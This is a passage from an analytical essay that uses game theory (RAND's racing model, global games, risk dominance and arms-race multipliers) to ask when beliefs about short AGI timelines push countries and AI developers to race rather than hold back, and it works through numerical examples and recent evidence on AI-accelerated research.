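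Players may also have options besides racing and restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. A country that didn't want to race could still have a reason to damage its rival's programme, and a promise to develop AI slowly would not rule out sabotage.

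None of these authors measured the incentives of real developers. Gan comes closest to a calibrated estimate, but he takes his scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats its 75 per cent as the upper end of a range. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever level would make them do so. At that speed, an extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the ability to pass risk on to others would explain why a company refused the delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Because he assumes the race from the start, his calculation shows how strong the predatory incentive would have to be to produce it, but not whether companies have an incentive that strong.

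## When does belief in short timelines make racing rational?

In RAND's one-shot game, AGI arrives as soon as the two countries have chosen, so their beliefs about its date cannot matter. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, in each of which both countries choose a speed and AGI arrives with a fixed probability h (they write it as 1 − p). If AGI arrives, the countries get the one-shot payoffs and the game ends. Otherwise they collect interim returns from the AI they already have and play another round. Short timelines mean a high h. If a round is a year, the average wait for AGI is ten years when h is 10 per cent and four years when h is 25 per cent.

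The interim returns are C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E.

Take a country whose rival always holds back. If it races for one round, there is a probability h that AGI arrives, and the country then gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, the predatory incentive from the one-shot game. With probability 1 − h AGI does not arrive, and the country's interim return is F instead of C. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

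h[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − h)(C − F).

In the running example, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is 16. RAND puts no numbers on the interim returns either, so we assume that C = 5, D = 3, E = 2 and F = 3. Racing alone then lowers a country's return by 2 in every round without AGI, perhaps because it spends heavily and ships products that customers trust less. With c = 10, the condition becomes 6h < 2(1 − h), so restraint is an equilibrium only if h is below 25 per cent. We calculated this threshold and the figures below ourselves.

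| Chance of AGI per round | Average wait in rounds | Gain from racing alone for a round, c = 10 | Same gain, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| 10% | 10 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | +2.0 | −3.0 |

If AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving in each round (h = 0.25), three rounds pass without it on average. A country that always races against a rival that never does gives up 2 in each of those rounds, so its expected loss equals the 6 it gains when AGI arrives. If h is higher, racing is the better choice even against this rival. If the rival does race, joining in gains 16h + (1 − h), which is positive at any h, so racing is an equilibrium in every row of the table.

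With c = 10, two governments that expect AGI in about ten years are in a coordination game. If they come to expect it in three years, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither has changed its mind about how valuable or dangerous AGI is.

With c = 20, restraint is an equilibrium at every h. A country that races alone loses 4 if AGI arrives and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected loss rises with the chance that AGI arrives in that round. Short timelines can stop restraint from being an equilibrium only if the prize outweighs the danger, which in this example means that c is below 16. If c is above 18, short timelines strengthen the reason to hold back. If c is between 16 and 18, restraint remains an equilibrium, but the expected loss from racing alone shrinks as AGI gets closer.

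The assumption that restraint pays better before AGI arrives is doubtful for companies, since the one with the best model can usually charge the most. Suppose a lone racer earns 7 instead of 3 in each round without AGI. Restraint is then never an equilibrium with c = 10, and with c = 20 it is one only if h is above a third. In the second case, a company would race for revenue while AGI was far off and have a reason to stop as it came near. Short timelines make the AGI payoffs count for more and the interim business for less, which can favour either racing or restraint.

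*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a similar dependence on timing using a different method, a simulation of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the finish line is near, the final prize is worth far more than the income from any single step, and unsafe development takes over unless the probability of disaster is above about 78 per cent. At probabilities between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though developers would do better if all were safe. When the finish line is very distant, the income along the way matters more than the prize, and the safe strategies do better.

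### Retaliation needs time

The analysis so far assumes that the rival holds back whatever the other country does. Repeated games usually make cooperation easier because players can punish each other. Abraham and colleagues examine the harshest such threat, known as a grim trigger, in which both countries hold back until one races, and from the next round onwards both race until AGI arrives. The country that races first gets a one-round head start, but it gives up the higher interim returns of mutual restraint and ensures that AGI will come out of a race.

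With c = 10, the two courses are worth the following by our calculation:

| Chance of AGI per round | Both keep holding back | Break away, then both race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105.0 | 78.6 |
| 25% | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| 70% | 62.1 | 62.5 |

With the threat of punishment, restraint stays rational until the chance of AGI reaches about 68 per cent a round, instead of 25 per cent. Above that, AGI is so likely to arrive during the head start that the punishment hardly matters. A round is the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If countries can do that in three months instead of a year, a 68 per cent chance of AGI within the year is only about a 25 per cent chance per round, well below the limit.

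These figures assume that the chance of AGI never changes, a limitation that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Most people who believe in short timelines expect it to rise. Suppose both countries know that it will eventually pass 68 per cent a round. From then on, both will race regardless of what the other has done, so in the preceding round neither can deter the other by threatening to race later. Without that threat, the limit in that round is 25 per cent again. If the chance is already higher, both race in that round too, which removes the threat from the round before it. By this reasoning, restraint ends as soon as the chance passes 25 per cent, which could be years before it reaches 68 per cent.

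Cooperation unravels in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. If everyone were certain that AGI would arrive in December 2029, nobody could be punished for racing in the final round, so everyone would race then, and nobody would have a reason to hold back in the round before. Uncertainty about the date helps because a country that starts racing can't be sure its rival will have no time to punish it. This unravelling doesn't happen with c = 20, since a country would want to hold back even in the last round if it expected its rival to do so.

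Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how the time for retaliation can shrink even while capabilities don't advance. In his example, a leading country pauses when its rival is six months behind, and the rival would at first need 12 months to catch up in secret. Both sides keep adding computing power, so after two years the rival would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, and below about 6.9 months the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. The agreement therefore becomes unsustainable after almost 19 months, though neither country has broken it.

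Retaliation has other limits. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, some developers copy their rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not change the outcome when the end of the race is near. Root finds that repeated play makes competition between the United States and China worse once preemptive strikes and decisive new weapons are possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verification slows the race during development but causes instability in the final "breakout" stage, when a head start may be enough to win.

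### Patience and the speed of safety research

In the RAND model, a high chance of AGI works much like impatience, because a country that expects the game to end soon gives little weight to later rounds. Fudenberg and Koh examine patience directly and find that it favours pacing. Firms that race get further ahead of safety research over time, so the danger grows, and a patient firm gives more weight to that later danger. If the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the safety threshold, patience has no effect on which equilibria exist.

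Faster safety research favors pacing mainly because firms then give up less growth by not racing. In the previous section's example, raising the speed of safety research from 50% to 90% of the firms' maximum lowers the cutoffs for the effective hazard from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make pacing an equilibrium.

Short timelines can undo this if they come from faster capability research. Suppose that AI assistance doubles the firms' maximum speed but does not help safety research. With a constant rate of disaster above the threshold, we calculate that the cutoffs rise from 0.1 and 0.2 to 1.1 and 2.2. A hazard of 0.5, which had ruled out the racing equilibrium, would now rule out pacing instead. If safety research doubled its speed as well, the cutoffs would rise only to 0.2 and 0.4. How much short timelines favor racing therefore depends on whether capability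 research alone has sped up or all research has.

### Two forecasts that can both come true

In the RAND model, racing affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If effort can make AGI arrive sooner, beliefs about timelines can also become self-fulfilling.

In a hypothetical case, two labs each invest heavily if they expect AGI within five years, and modestly otherwise. AGI arrives in four years if both invest heavily, in six if only one does, and in ten if neither does.

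| Forecast both labs believe | What they do | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Both invest heavily | 4 years |
| 5 years | Both invest heavily | 4 years |
| 7 years | Both invest modestly | 10 years |
| 10 years | Both invest modestly | 10 years |

A forecast that AGI will arrive in four years and a forecast of ten years are both self-confirming, because if both labs believe either one, they act in ways that make it true. If the labs disagree, only the one that expects AGI in four years invests heavily, and AGI arrives in six.

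An early forecast can create the conditions for a race by attracting money that brings AGI closer. With c = 10 in the RAND example, restraint is an equilibrium if the average wait is ten years, but not if it is three. If the forecast drew in enough money to shorten the wait from ten years to three, the countries would end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who studied only their incentives at that point would correctly conclude that they would race whatever they expected of each other. But they might have avoided the race if they had believed from the start that AGI was ten years away.

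Two different forecasts can each be self-confirming only if heavy investment would bring AGI within the five years and modest investment would not. If heavy investment shortened the wait only from ten years to eight, a forecast of four years would be wrong even if everyone believed it. If AGI would arrive in four and a half years even with modest investment, a forecast of ten years would be wrong.

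### How far effort moves the date

Extra computing power probably has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If nothing else changed the pace, cutting a ten-year wait to four years would then take about six times as much computing power. In his calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. A lab that speeds up its research because it believes in short timelines can therefore bring the date closer for a rival that doesn't share that belief.

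*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect the "time horizon" of AI agents. This measure, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of time horizons.

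They then applied OpenAI's own projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly after about 2028. In that scenario, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Completing such tasks is not AGI, but the gap between 2029 and 2033 is large enough to move the milestone into or out of a five-year horizon, as the self-confirming forecasts require.

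Their evidence is limited to comparisons between models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found roughly the relationship their theory predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. The more important limitation is that they assume computing power, not research labour, holds back the discovery of better algorithms. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing more chips.

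Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to maintain Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that progress is steady. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months, down from an original estimate of seven. The faster trend covers only coding tasks, on which AI companies concentrate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that recent models materially speed up software developers, whereas early 2025 models slowed them down.

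In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

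The gains from AI assistance must be limited while people still do part of the work. Thomas Kwa points out that far more code does not mean proportionally faster research if other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and the rest can't be sped up, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. This objection applies less to METR's measure than to counts of code, because METR's measure tracks how good the models are.

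If AI does much of the research, early investment can bring AGI's arrival forward by more than the same money could when people did all the research, because it hastens the AI that speeds up everything after it. But once that AI exists, progress depends less on whether investors still believe in short timelines. Gan's scenario has a similar feedback. The race lasts 18 months, but AI covers the second half of the distance in the last three months, so a loss of confidence in month 15 would have little time to change anything.

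A shared belief that AGI was distant could thus have delayed it much more in 2020 than in late 2026. That belief may no longer be self-confirming, though this depends on whether AI-assisted research keeps accelerating without matching growth in chips. If it does not, the results of Whitfill and colleagues still apply, and a slump in investment could postpone AGI by years.

### Does a near date make players more careful?

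Someone might object that the argument above treats the danger as fixed while the date moves closer. People tend to take a danger more seriously when it is near, so short timelines could persuade developers to slow down. Amodei cited the sharp acceleration of AI since the summer of 2026 as one of two reasons for his call to slow down.

His case is ambiguous evidence, however. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and a leader has more to gain from a general slowdown than a company that needs to catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who had no such lead, also responded favourably, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a general slowdown.

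The RAND example can accommodate the objection. If a shorter wait also makes both countries raise their estimate of c from 10 to 20, restraint, which was impossible when h was above 25 per cent, becomes an equilibrium at any h. The outcome depends on whether a shorter wait raises the perceived danger faster than the perceived prize, and a government that starts to take AGI seriously may well revise both.

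*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a more formal reason to expect caution later. In its model, the risk of disaster stays the same or rises as the technology advances, while the proportional gain from further progress shrinks relative to that risk. At first, each firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops, so the game shifts from a prisoner's dilemma towards a coordination game as the firms approach the danger. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they do stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

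How dangerous a developer expects AGI to be also depends on how much it trusts its own precautions. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A developer that believes this has a reason to want more time for everyone's safety work. But if it also thinks it is more careful than its rivals, the saviour premium gives it a reason to hurry.

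Fear of AGI does not remove the racing equilibrium in RAND's model, because c still cancels out when the rival is racing. With c = 20 and a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the next round, a country loses 3 by racing if its rival holds back, but gains 8.5 by racing if its rival races too.

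## If both outcomes are possible, which one do players choose?

Consider a country that would lose 3 by racing alone and gain 8.5 by joining a race. It does better on average by holding back only if its rival is at least 74 per cent likely to hold back too, because 8.5 / (8.5 + 3) = 0.74. In the one-shot RAND example, a country loses c − 16 by starting a race and gains 16 by joining one, so the required probability is 16/c. That is 80 per cent if c is 20 and 8 per cent if c is 200.

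The models so far do not determine how confident a country should be. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, trace this gap to two simplifying assumptions. One is that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The other is that each player is certain what the others will do. Abraham and colleagues list the common knowledge assumption as a limitation of their model, since real governments may have private information about AGI. Even a tiny amount of private information can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

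### Reasoning inward from the extremes

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced global games, which show this. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small private error.

Suppose the countries in the RAND example are uncertain about c, the shared cost of a race. Each country has an estimate of c that may be up to 2 too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. It has no other information about c and acts on its own estimate. The figures below are our own calculations.

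A country whose estimate is below 16 races, because racing is better whatever its rival does. A country whose estimate is 17 would lose 1 by racing if it were sure that its rival would hold back. But there is a 28 per cent chance that the rival's estimate is below 16, in which case the rival will certainly race. Even if the rival holds back at every other estimate, the country gains 0.28 × 16 − 0.72 × 1 = 3.8 on average by racing.

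By the same calculation, racing is better at every estimate up to 18.1. Both countries can work this out, so each knows that the other races below 18.1, which makes racing better up to 19.6. The next rounds of reasoning extend the range to 20.9 and then 22.0. The steps get shorter but continue until 32. A country with an estimate of exactly 32 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so racing gives it an even chance of gaining 16 or losing 16. With smaller errors, the argument would take more steps but still end at 32.

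A country that estimates 30 knows that c is at least 28, and therefore that restraint would be an equilibrium if both countries could count on it. It races anyway, because its rival may have a slightly lower estimate and may worry about facing a country with an even lower one. The chain ends with a country for which racing is better whatever its rival does.

A similar argument can spread restraint from very high estimates to lower ones, but it doesn't work in the RAND model. Joining a race gains 16 at any c, so a country whose rival races will race too, however high its estimate. Suppose instead that a second racer adds enough danger to outweigh this gain once c reaches 200. A country that estimates 199 then sees a 28 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is above 200, in which case the rival will certainly hold back. Racing would leave the country about 40 worse off on average, even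 if the rival raced at every estimate below 200, so it holds back. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates, down to 32, where it meets the earlier argument.

Without such a starting point, private error rules out restraint below 32 but not racing above it. If each country expected the other to race at every estimate, both would still be right. So the claim that players choose restraint above 32 requires some circumstances, however unlikely, in which a country would hold back even if the other raced.

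### The player on the threshold

A player whose estimate lies exactly on the threshold has no idea how that estimate ranks among the others. Suppose there are five developers. The one at the threshold knows roughly how dangerous AGI is, but not whether its own error was larger or smaller than everyone else's. Its estimate is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. If developers with lower estimates race, it must give a one-in-five chance to each possible number of rivals racing, from zero to four. In a very large group, every share of rivals from none to all is equally likely.

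Morris and Shin call such beliefs "Laplacian", after Laplace, who recommended treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. The belief is wrong away from the threshold. A country that estimates 50 can be nearly certain that its rival's estimate is also above 32. But it would make the same choice if it thought its rival was equally likely to race or not. A player can therefore skip the long chain of reasoning and just estimate the payoffs, assume that every possible proportion of rivals racing is equally likely, and choose the action with the higher expected payoff.

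With two players, racing has an even chance of bringing the predatory incentive or the preemptive one, so restraint is better if a player would lose more by breaking mutual restraint than they would gain by joining a race. The game theorists Harsanyi and Selten had already called the equilibrium that passes this test "risk dominant", and Carlsson and van Damme proved that players in two-player, two-action games choose it as the errors shrink to zero.

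In the one-shot example, the rule is c − 16 > 16, or c > 32:

| Shared cost c | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | Equilibria with common knowledge | Choice with slight private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No level is enough | Racing only | Racing |
| 20 | 80% | Racing and restraint | Racing |
| 24 | 67% | Racing and restraint | Racing |
| 32 | 50% | Racing and restraint | Dividing line |
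| 40 | 40% | Racing and restraint | Restraint |
| 200 | 8% | Racing and restraint | Restraint |

At every c in this table, both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing by c. When c is 24, they race even though mutual restraint would be stable. Morris and Shin draw the same conclusion about investors, who pass up joint investments in their example that would benefit all of them.

The rule also raises the thresholds of other models. In the superintelligence game from the earlier blog post, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes an equilibrium at a 10 per cent chance of disaster. By our calculation, it becomes the better bet only at about 18 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. So people who agree that a safe equilibrium exists may still disagree about whether anyone would choose it.

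### Short timelines look worse

The same rule applies to the version of the RAND game with many rounds, in which AGI arrives with probability h in each. With c = 10, a country that races alone until AGI arrives loses 2(1 − h) − 6h per round, and one that joins a racing rival gains 16h + (1 − h). Restraint is the better bet if

2(1 − h) − 6h > 16h + (1 − h),

which simplifies to h < 1/23, or about 4.3 per cent a round. With common knowledge, restraint was an equilibrium up to 25 per cent. Between these two figures it remains a possible equilibrium, but one that uncertain players abandon. If a round is a year, they give up on restraint when the average wait for AGI falls below 23 years, although it would still be stable, if they could trust each other, until the wait fell to four.

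| Chance of AGI per round | Loss from racing alone, c = 10 | Loss from racing alone, c = 20 | Gain from joining a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 50% | −2.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

The result for c = 20 partly reverses a conclusion of the previous section. Short timelines still strengthen the reason not to start a race, as the third column shows, but they strengthen the reason to join one much more, because nearly all of the value of being first depends on AGI arriving. Restraint is an equilibrium at any h, but with c = 20 it is the better bet only while h is below about 7.7 per cent. If c is 32 or more, restraint is the better bet however soon AGI is expected.

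All these numbers depend on the interim payoffs we assumed. We also assumed that each country picks a course and sticks to it until AGI arrives, so 4.3 per cent is pessimistic for countries that can respond to each other.

### Panic and fundamentals together

Economists long disagreed about whether bank runs are panics or reactions to bad news about the bank. In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) changed Diamond and Dybvig's model so that the state of the economy determines which equilibrium occurs. The probability that the bank's long-term project succeeds depends on this state, and each depositor receives a private signal of the state with a small error. In the worst states, a patient depositor should withdraw even if all the other patient depositors wait. In the best states, waiting is safe whatever the others do. Between these extremes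 is a single threshold, and patient depositors withdraw if their signals fall below it.

Weak fundamentals therefore trigger the run. Yet in most of the states where a run happens, the bank could have made waiting worthwhile for everyone who waited. As Goldstein and Pauzner put it, the fundamentals "do not determine agents' actions directly". They coordinate what depositors expect of each other, and each depositor runs out of fear that the others will. The same run can therefore result from both weak fundamentals and panic.

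Diamond's bank from the first section shows how strong this fear can be. Suppose a patient depositor treats every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 as equally likely and cares only about the expected amount of money. By our calculation, withdrawing is worth $1.24 and waiting $0.89. If depositors had slight private doubts about this bank, they would run on it even though its project doubles their money. For waiting to be worth more, the project would have to return about $2.77 on the dollar. A bank that promises less for early withdrawal is safer. Goldstein and Pauzner find that if it promises only what the project would fetch when stopped early, the only runs left are those in which stopping the project is best.

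An earlier model by Morris and Shin (1998) applies the same reasoning to speculators who attack a currency with a fixed exchange rate. The government gives up the fixed rate if enough of them attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack earns each attacker 10, costs 3 to join, and succeeds if 60 per cent of speculators take part. A speculator who considers every level of participation equally likely expects a 40 per cent chance of success. That chance is worth 4, more than the cost of 3, so the speculator attacks. If larger reserves raise the required share to 80 per cent, the chance falls to 20 per cent, worth only 2, and nobody attacks. The extra reserves deter the attack by changing what speculators expect of each other, so the government never has to spend them.

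The AGI example also has three ranges. If c is below 16, each country races for the prize, even if it trusts its rival completely. If c is between 16 and 32, each races only because it fears that the other will. If c is above 32, both hold back, provided that the reasoning has a starting point. Suppose a technical advance persuades both governments that AGI is somewhat safer than they had thought, and c falls from 34 to 30. A race begins. A historian could correctly attribute it to the advance, and the governments could correctly say that each is racing because it fears the other will. Evidence that a race followed real news about the technology therefore does not count against its being self-fulfilling.

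This complicates the test from the first section, which asked whether a different shared expectation would have sustained restraint. Between 16 and 32, it still would have. But countries with only private estimates cannot arrive at that expectation, because the facts already determine what each should expect of the other. Urging them to be more trusting would not be enough. Either the payoffs must change, or the countries need information that they know they share.

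### Weapons that deter and weapons that do not

The distinction between predatory and preemptive incentives comes from research on war. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two armed groups that decide in each period whether to attack. While both stay peaceful, each receives π per period, so permanent peace is worth π/(1 − δ), where δ is how much the groups value the next period relative to this one. An attack ends the peace for good. A group gets F if it attacks alone, W if both attack, and S if only its rival attacks, where F > W > S.

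The predatory incentive is F − π/(1 − δ), and the preemptive incentive is W − S. With common knowledge of the payoffs, peace is sustainable if the predatory incentive is zero or less, and the size of the preemptive one makes no difference. No group in a peaceful equilibrium expects to be surprised, so it doesn't matter how bad a surprise would be. If the groups have slightly different private assessments of what peace is worth, the condition for two equally strong groups becomes

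F − π/(1 − δ) + W − S < 0.

Peace can now last only if the two incentives add up to less than zero. This is the same rule as before: the loss from breaking the peace must exceed the gain from preempting. As in RAND's model, mutual attack is always an equilibrium, so meeting this condition does not guarantee peace.

More weapons make war worse for everyone. With common knowledge this always helps peace, because attacking becomes less attractive. With private error it can do the opposite, if being surprised becomes much worse than attacking at the same time. The numbers in this table are our own illustration, with permanent peace worth 100 to each side:

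| Weapons | Surprise the rival (F) | Both attack (W) | Be surprised (S) | Loss from breaking the peace | Gain from preempting | Peace with private error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 90 | 60 | 55 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −480 | −490 | −500 | 580 | 10 | Yes |

With common knowledge, peace would be sustainable in all three rows. Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this pattern to reconcile the widely held views that nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. After a nuclear exchange it hardly matters who fired first, so preempting gains little. With guns, the side that shoots first may be the only one to survive.

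AGI could resemble either kind of weapon. The cost c in RAND's model works like nuclear weapons, since it falls on both countries equally and leaves the gain from joining a race at 16. A larger first-mover advantage works like the guns. It raises both the temptation to start a race and the loss from being left behind, so it counts twice. If second place is worth 60 instead of 20, restraint is an equilibrium when c is above 8 and the better bet when c is above 16. If a lone sprinter is certain to win, those thresholds are 40 and 80. People who expect AGI to give the winner lasting dominance without harming the winner are describing an extreme version of the intermediate weapon, while those who expect it to endanger everybody are describing something closer to the bomb.

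The incentive to preempt also changes the effect of outside help. If peacekeepers promise to arrive after fighting has begun, war becomes more likely under common knowledge, because the promise shortens the punishment for starting one. But the same promise can help when each side's information contains some private error, because a surprise attack would then do less harm to its victim. The promise is most useful in conflicts where that victim would otherwise fall further and further behind. Many people fear the same for the country that comes second to AGI.

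### Do AGI developers fit the theory?

In Morris and Shin's investment example, the threshold is the same for any number of players, but only because each additional investor helps the others by the same amount. AGI may be different because one racer may be enough to endanger everyone, as in RAND's model. A developer would then gain from restraint only if all its rivals held back. With five developers, a developer at the threshold would put the chance of that at one in five. If joining a race still gains 16 regardless of how many are racing, we calculate that restraint is the better bet only when c is above 80, compared with 32 for two developers. Fear therefore becomes harder to overcome as the number of developers grows, even if none becomes more reckless.

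Developers can also choose among many speeds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small private errors still leave a single outcome in games with any number of players and actions, if each player has more incentive to choose a higher action when the others choose higher actions. But which outcome survives may depend on the exact pattern of the errors. The thresholds of 32 and 4.3 per cent should not be applied to a contest with many speeds.

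Unequal strength can make restraint easier or harder. Under Chassang and Padró i Miquel's condition for unequal players, peace lasts if the product of the two sides' losses from breaking it exceeds the product of their gains from preempting. Suppose that joining a race would gain each country 16, for a product of 256. If one country would lose 30 by starting a race and the other 10, the product is 300 and restraint survives. If the losses are 38 and 2, the product is only 76 and both countries race, although the average loss is still 20. The country that would lose only 2 barely prefers restraint, and fear that it will race can lead the other to race too.

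A large gap in strength may instead calm both sides, because the stronger has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker has little to gain by striking first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that peace can then last where equal rivals would fight, as long as the weaker side can still do enough damage to deter the stronger. In separate work, they find that peace is harder to sustain when only the stronger country acquires defensive weapons, since its rival can no longer retaliate effectively. So if a far weaker AI power had no means of hurting the leader, the leader would not fear an attack but could still be tempted to strike first.

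Repeated moves make restraint much easier to sustain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game has the same structure as the grim trigger in the previous section. Under their condition, restraint in the RAND example with c = 10 is the better bet up to about a 39 per cent chance of AGI per round. This limit is below the 68 per cent possible with common knowledge, but far above 4.3 per cent. The improvement depends on the chance of AGI staying constant. If both countries know that it will some day pass 39 per cent, restraint unravels as in the previous section, and the limit falls back to 4.3 per cent.

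Players who move repeatedly also learn. *Global Games*, a set of lecture notes by Yildiz, describes a model in which people repeatedly decide whether to attack a regime of unknown strength. If the regime survives the first attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. Attacks may then stop, or they may resume after quiet periods. Two countries that came close to racing and then drew back might learn something similar about each other. When players learn this way, a game may no longer have the single threshold that makes the one-shot theory simple.

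The theory applies only when racing is a strategic complement, and in some contests it is not. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two countries that may each seize part of a disputed territory and dare the other to resist. If conflict would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, each country acts aggressively out of fear of the other. If conflict would be very harmful, the game becomes chicken, and a country acts aggressively because it expects its rival to give way. If the US government believed its rival would slow down in response to an American sprint, it would be playing chicken, and reassuring it that the rival is peaceful would encourage it to race.

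Errors in judging AGI are also large. The models discussed earlier use probabilities of catastrophe from a race of anywhere from 15 to 75 per cent. Large errors alone do not break the argument, but if the players also share a good deal of information, both equilibria can return. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, study a game with errors that do not vanish. Over a middle range of payoffs, both actions remain reasonable, so players can keep doing what they did before. A large shock changes this. Morris and Yildiz assume that very large changes usually have a common cause, so a player whose own prospects suddenly worsen concludes that everyone's have, but cannot tell whether it has been hit harder than the others. It is then in the same position as the player on the threshold and takes the risk-dominant action.

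For AGI, this would make the speed of a change in c matter as well as its size. If c drifted down from 40 to 28 over several years, countries used to restraint might keep holding back. If it fell to 28 suddenly after a surprising breakthrough, they would race. A sudden change can also favour restraint. If an accident raised c from 28 to 40 overnight, racing countries might stop, whereas they could keep racing if c rose slowly to the same level.

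Finally, governments and companies may not reason this way at all. They can reach the same decision without the whole chain of elimination by treating the rival's choice as a coin toss, but either way they must be unsure what the rival will do. The Treasury official who told Axios that "the Chinese won't pause" expressed no such doubt, and in RAND's model a government that is certain its rival won't pause will race even if c is 200.

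## Can fear of one committed racer set everyone racing?

In a global game, countries race because each sees a shared danger slightly differently. Rivals may also agree about the danger but suspect that one of them would race even if everyone else held back. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that this suspicion can make an arms race certain even when hardly any player would race regardless of what the others did.

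Their model has two players who decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If we read "build" as "race", each player pays a cost c for racing. The cost may be financial, political or moral. Each player knows its own c, which tells it nothing about the other's. A player that races alone gains μ, and one that holds back while its rival races loses d:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
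| **Hold back** | 0 | −d |
| **Race** | μ − c | −c |

A player whose c is between μ and d wants to do whatever its rival does, and likes mutual restraint best. A player whose c is below μ is a committed racer, which races whatever it expects its rival to do.

The following numbers and results are our own illustration. Suppose that d = 100, μ = 1, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Then one player in 80 is a committed racer, and the other 79 would hold back if they could count on their rival to do the same.

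### How the fear spreads

A player with a cost of 2 would lose 1 if it raced and its rival did not. But there is a 1.25 per cent chance that its rival is a committed racer, in which case racing saves the player 98. Racing gains it 0.24 on average, so it races, as does every player with a cost up to 2.2. A player with a cost of 3 would not race if it had only committed racers to fear. But it now also has to fear the players with costs between 1 and 2.2, so it races too.

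| Round of reasoning | Players race if their cost is below | Share of players racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 31.3 | 39% |
| 14 | 79.0 | 99% |
| 15 | 80 | 100% |

Making committed racers rarer only lengthens the chain. If μ is 0.01, one player in 8,000 is committed, and the fear reaches everyone in 35 rounds instead of 15.

Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" determines whether the chain can stop. It is

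F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c,

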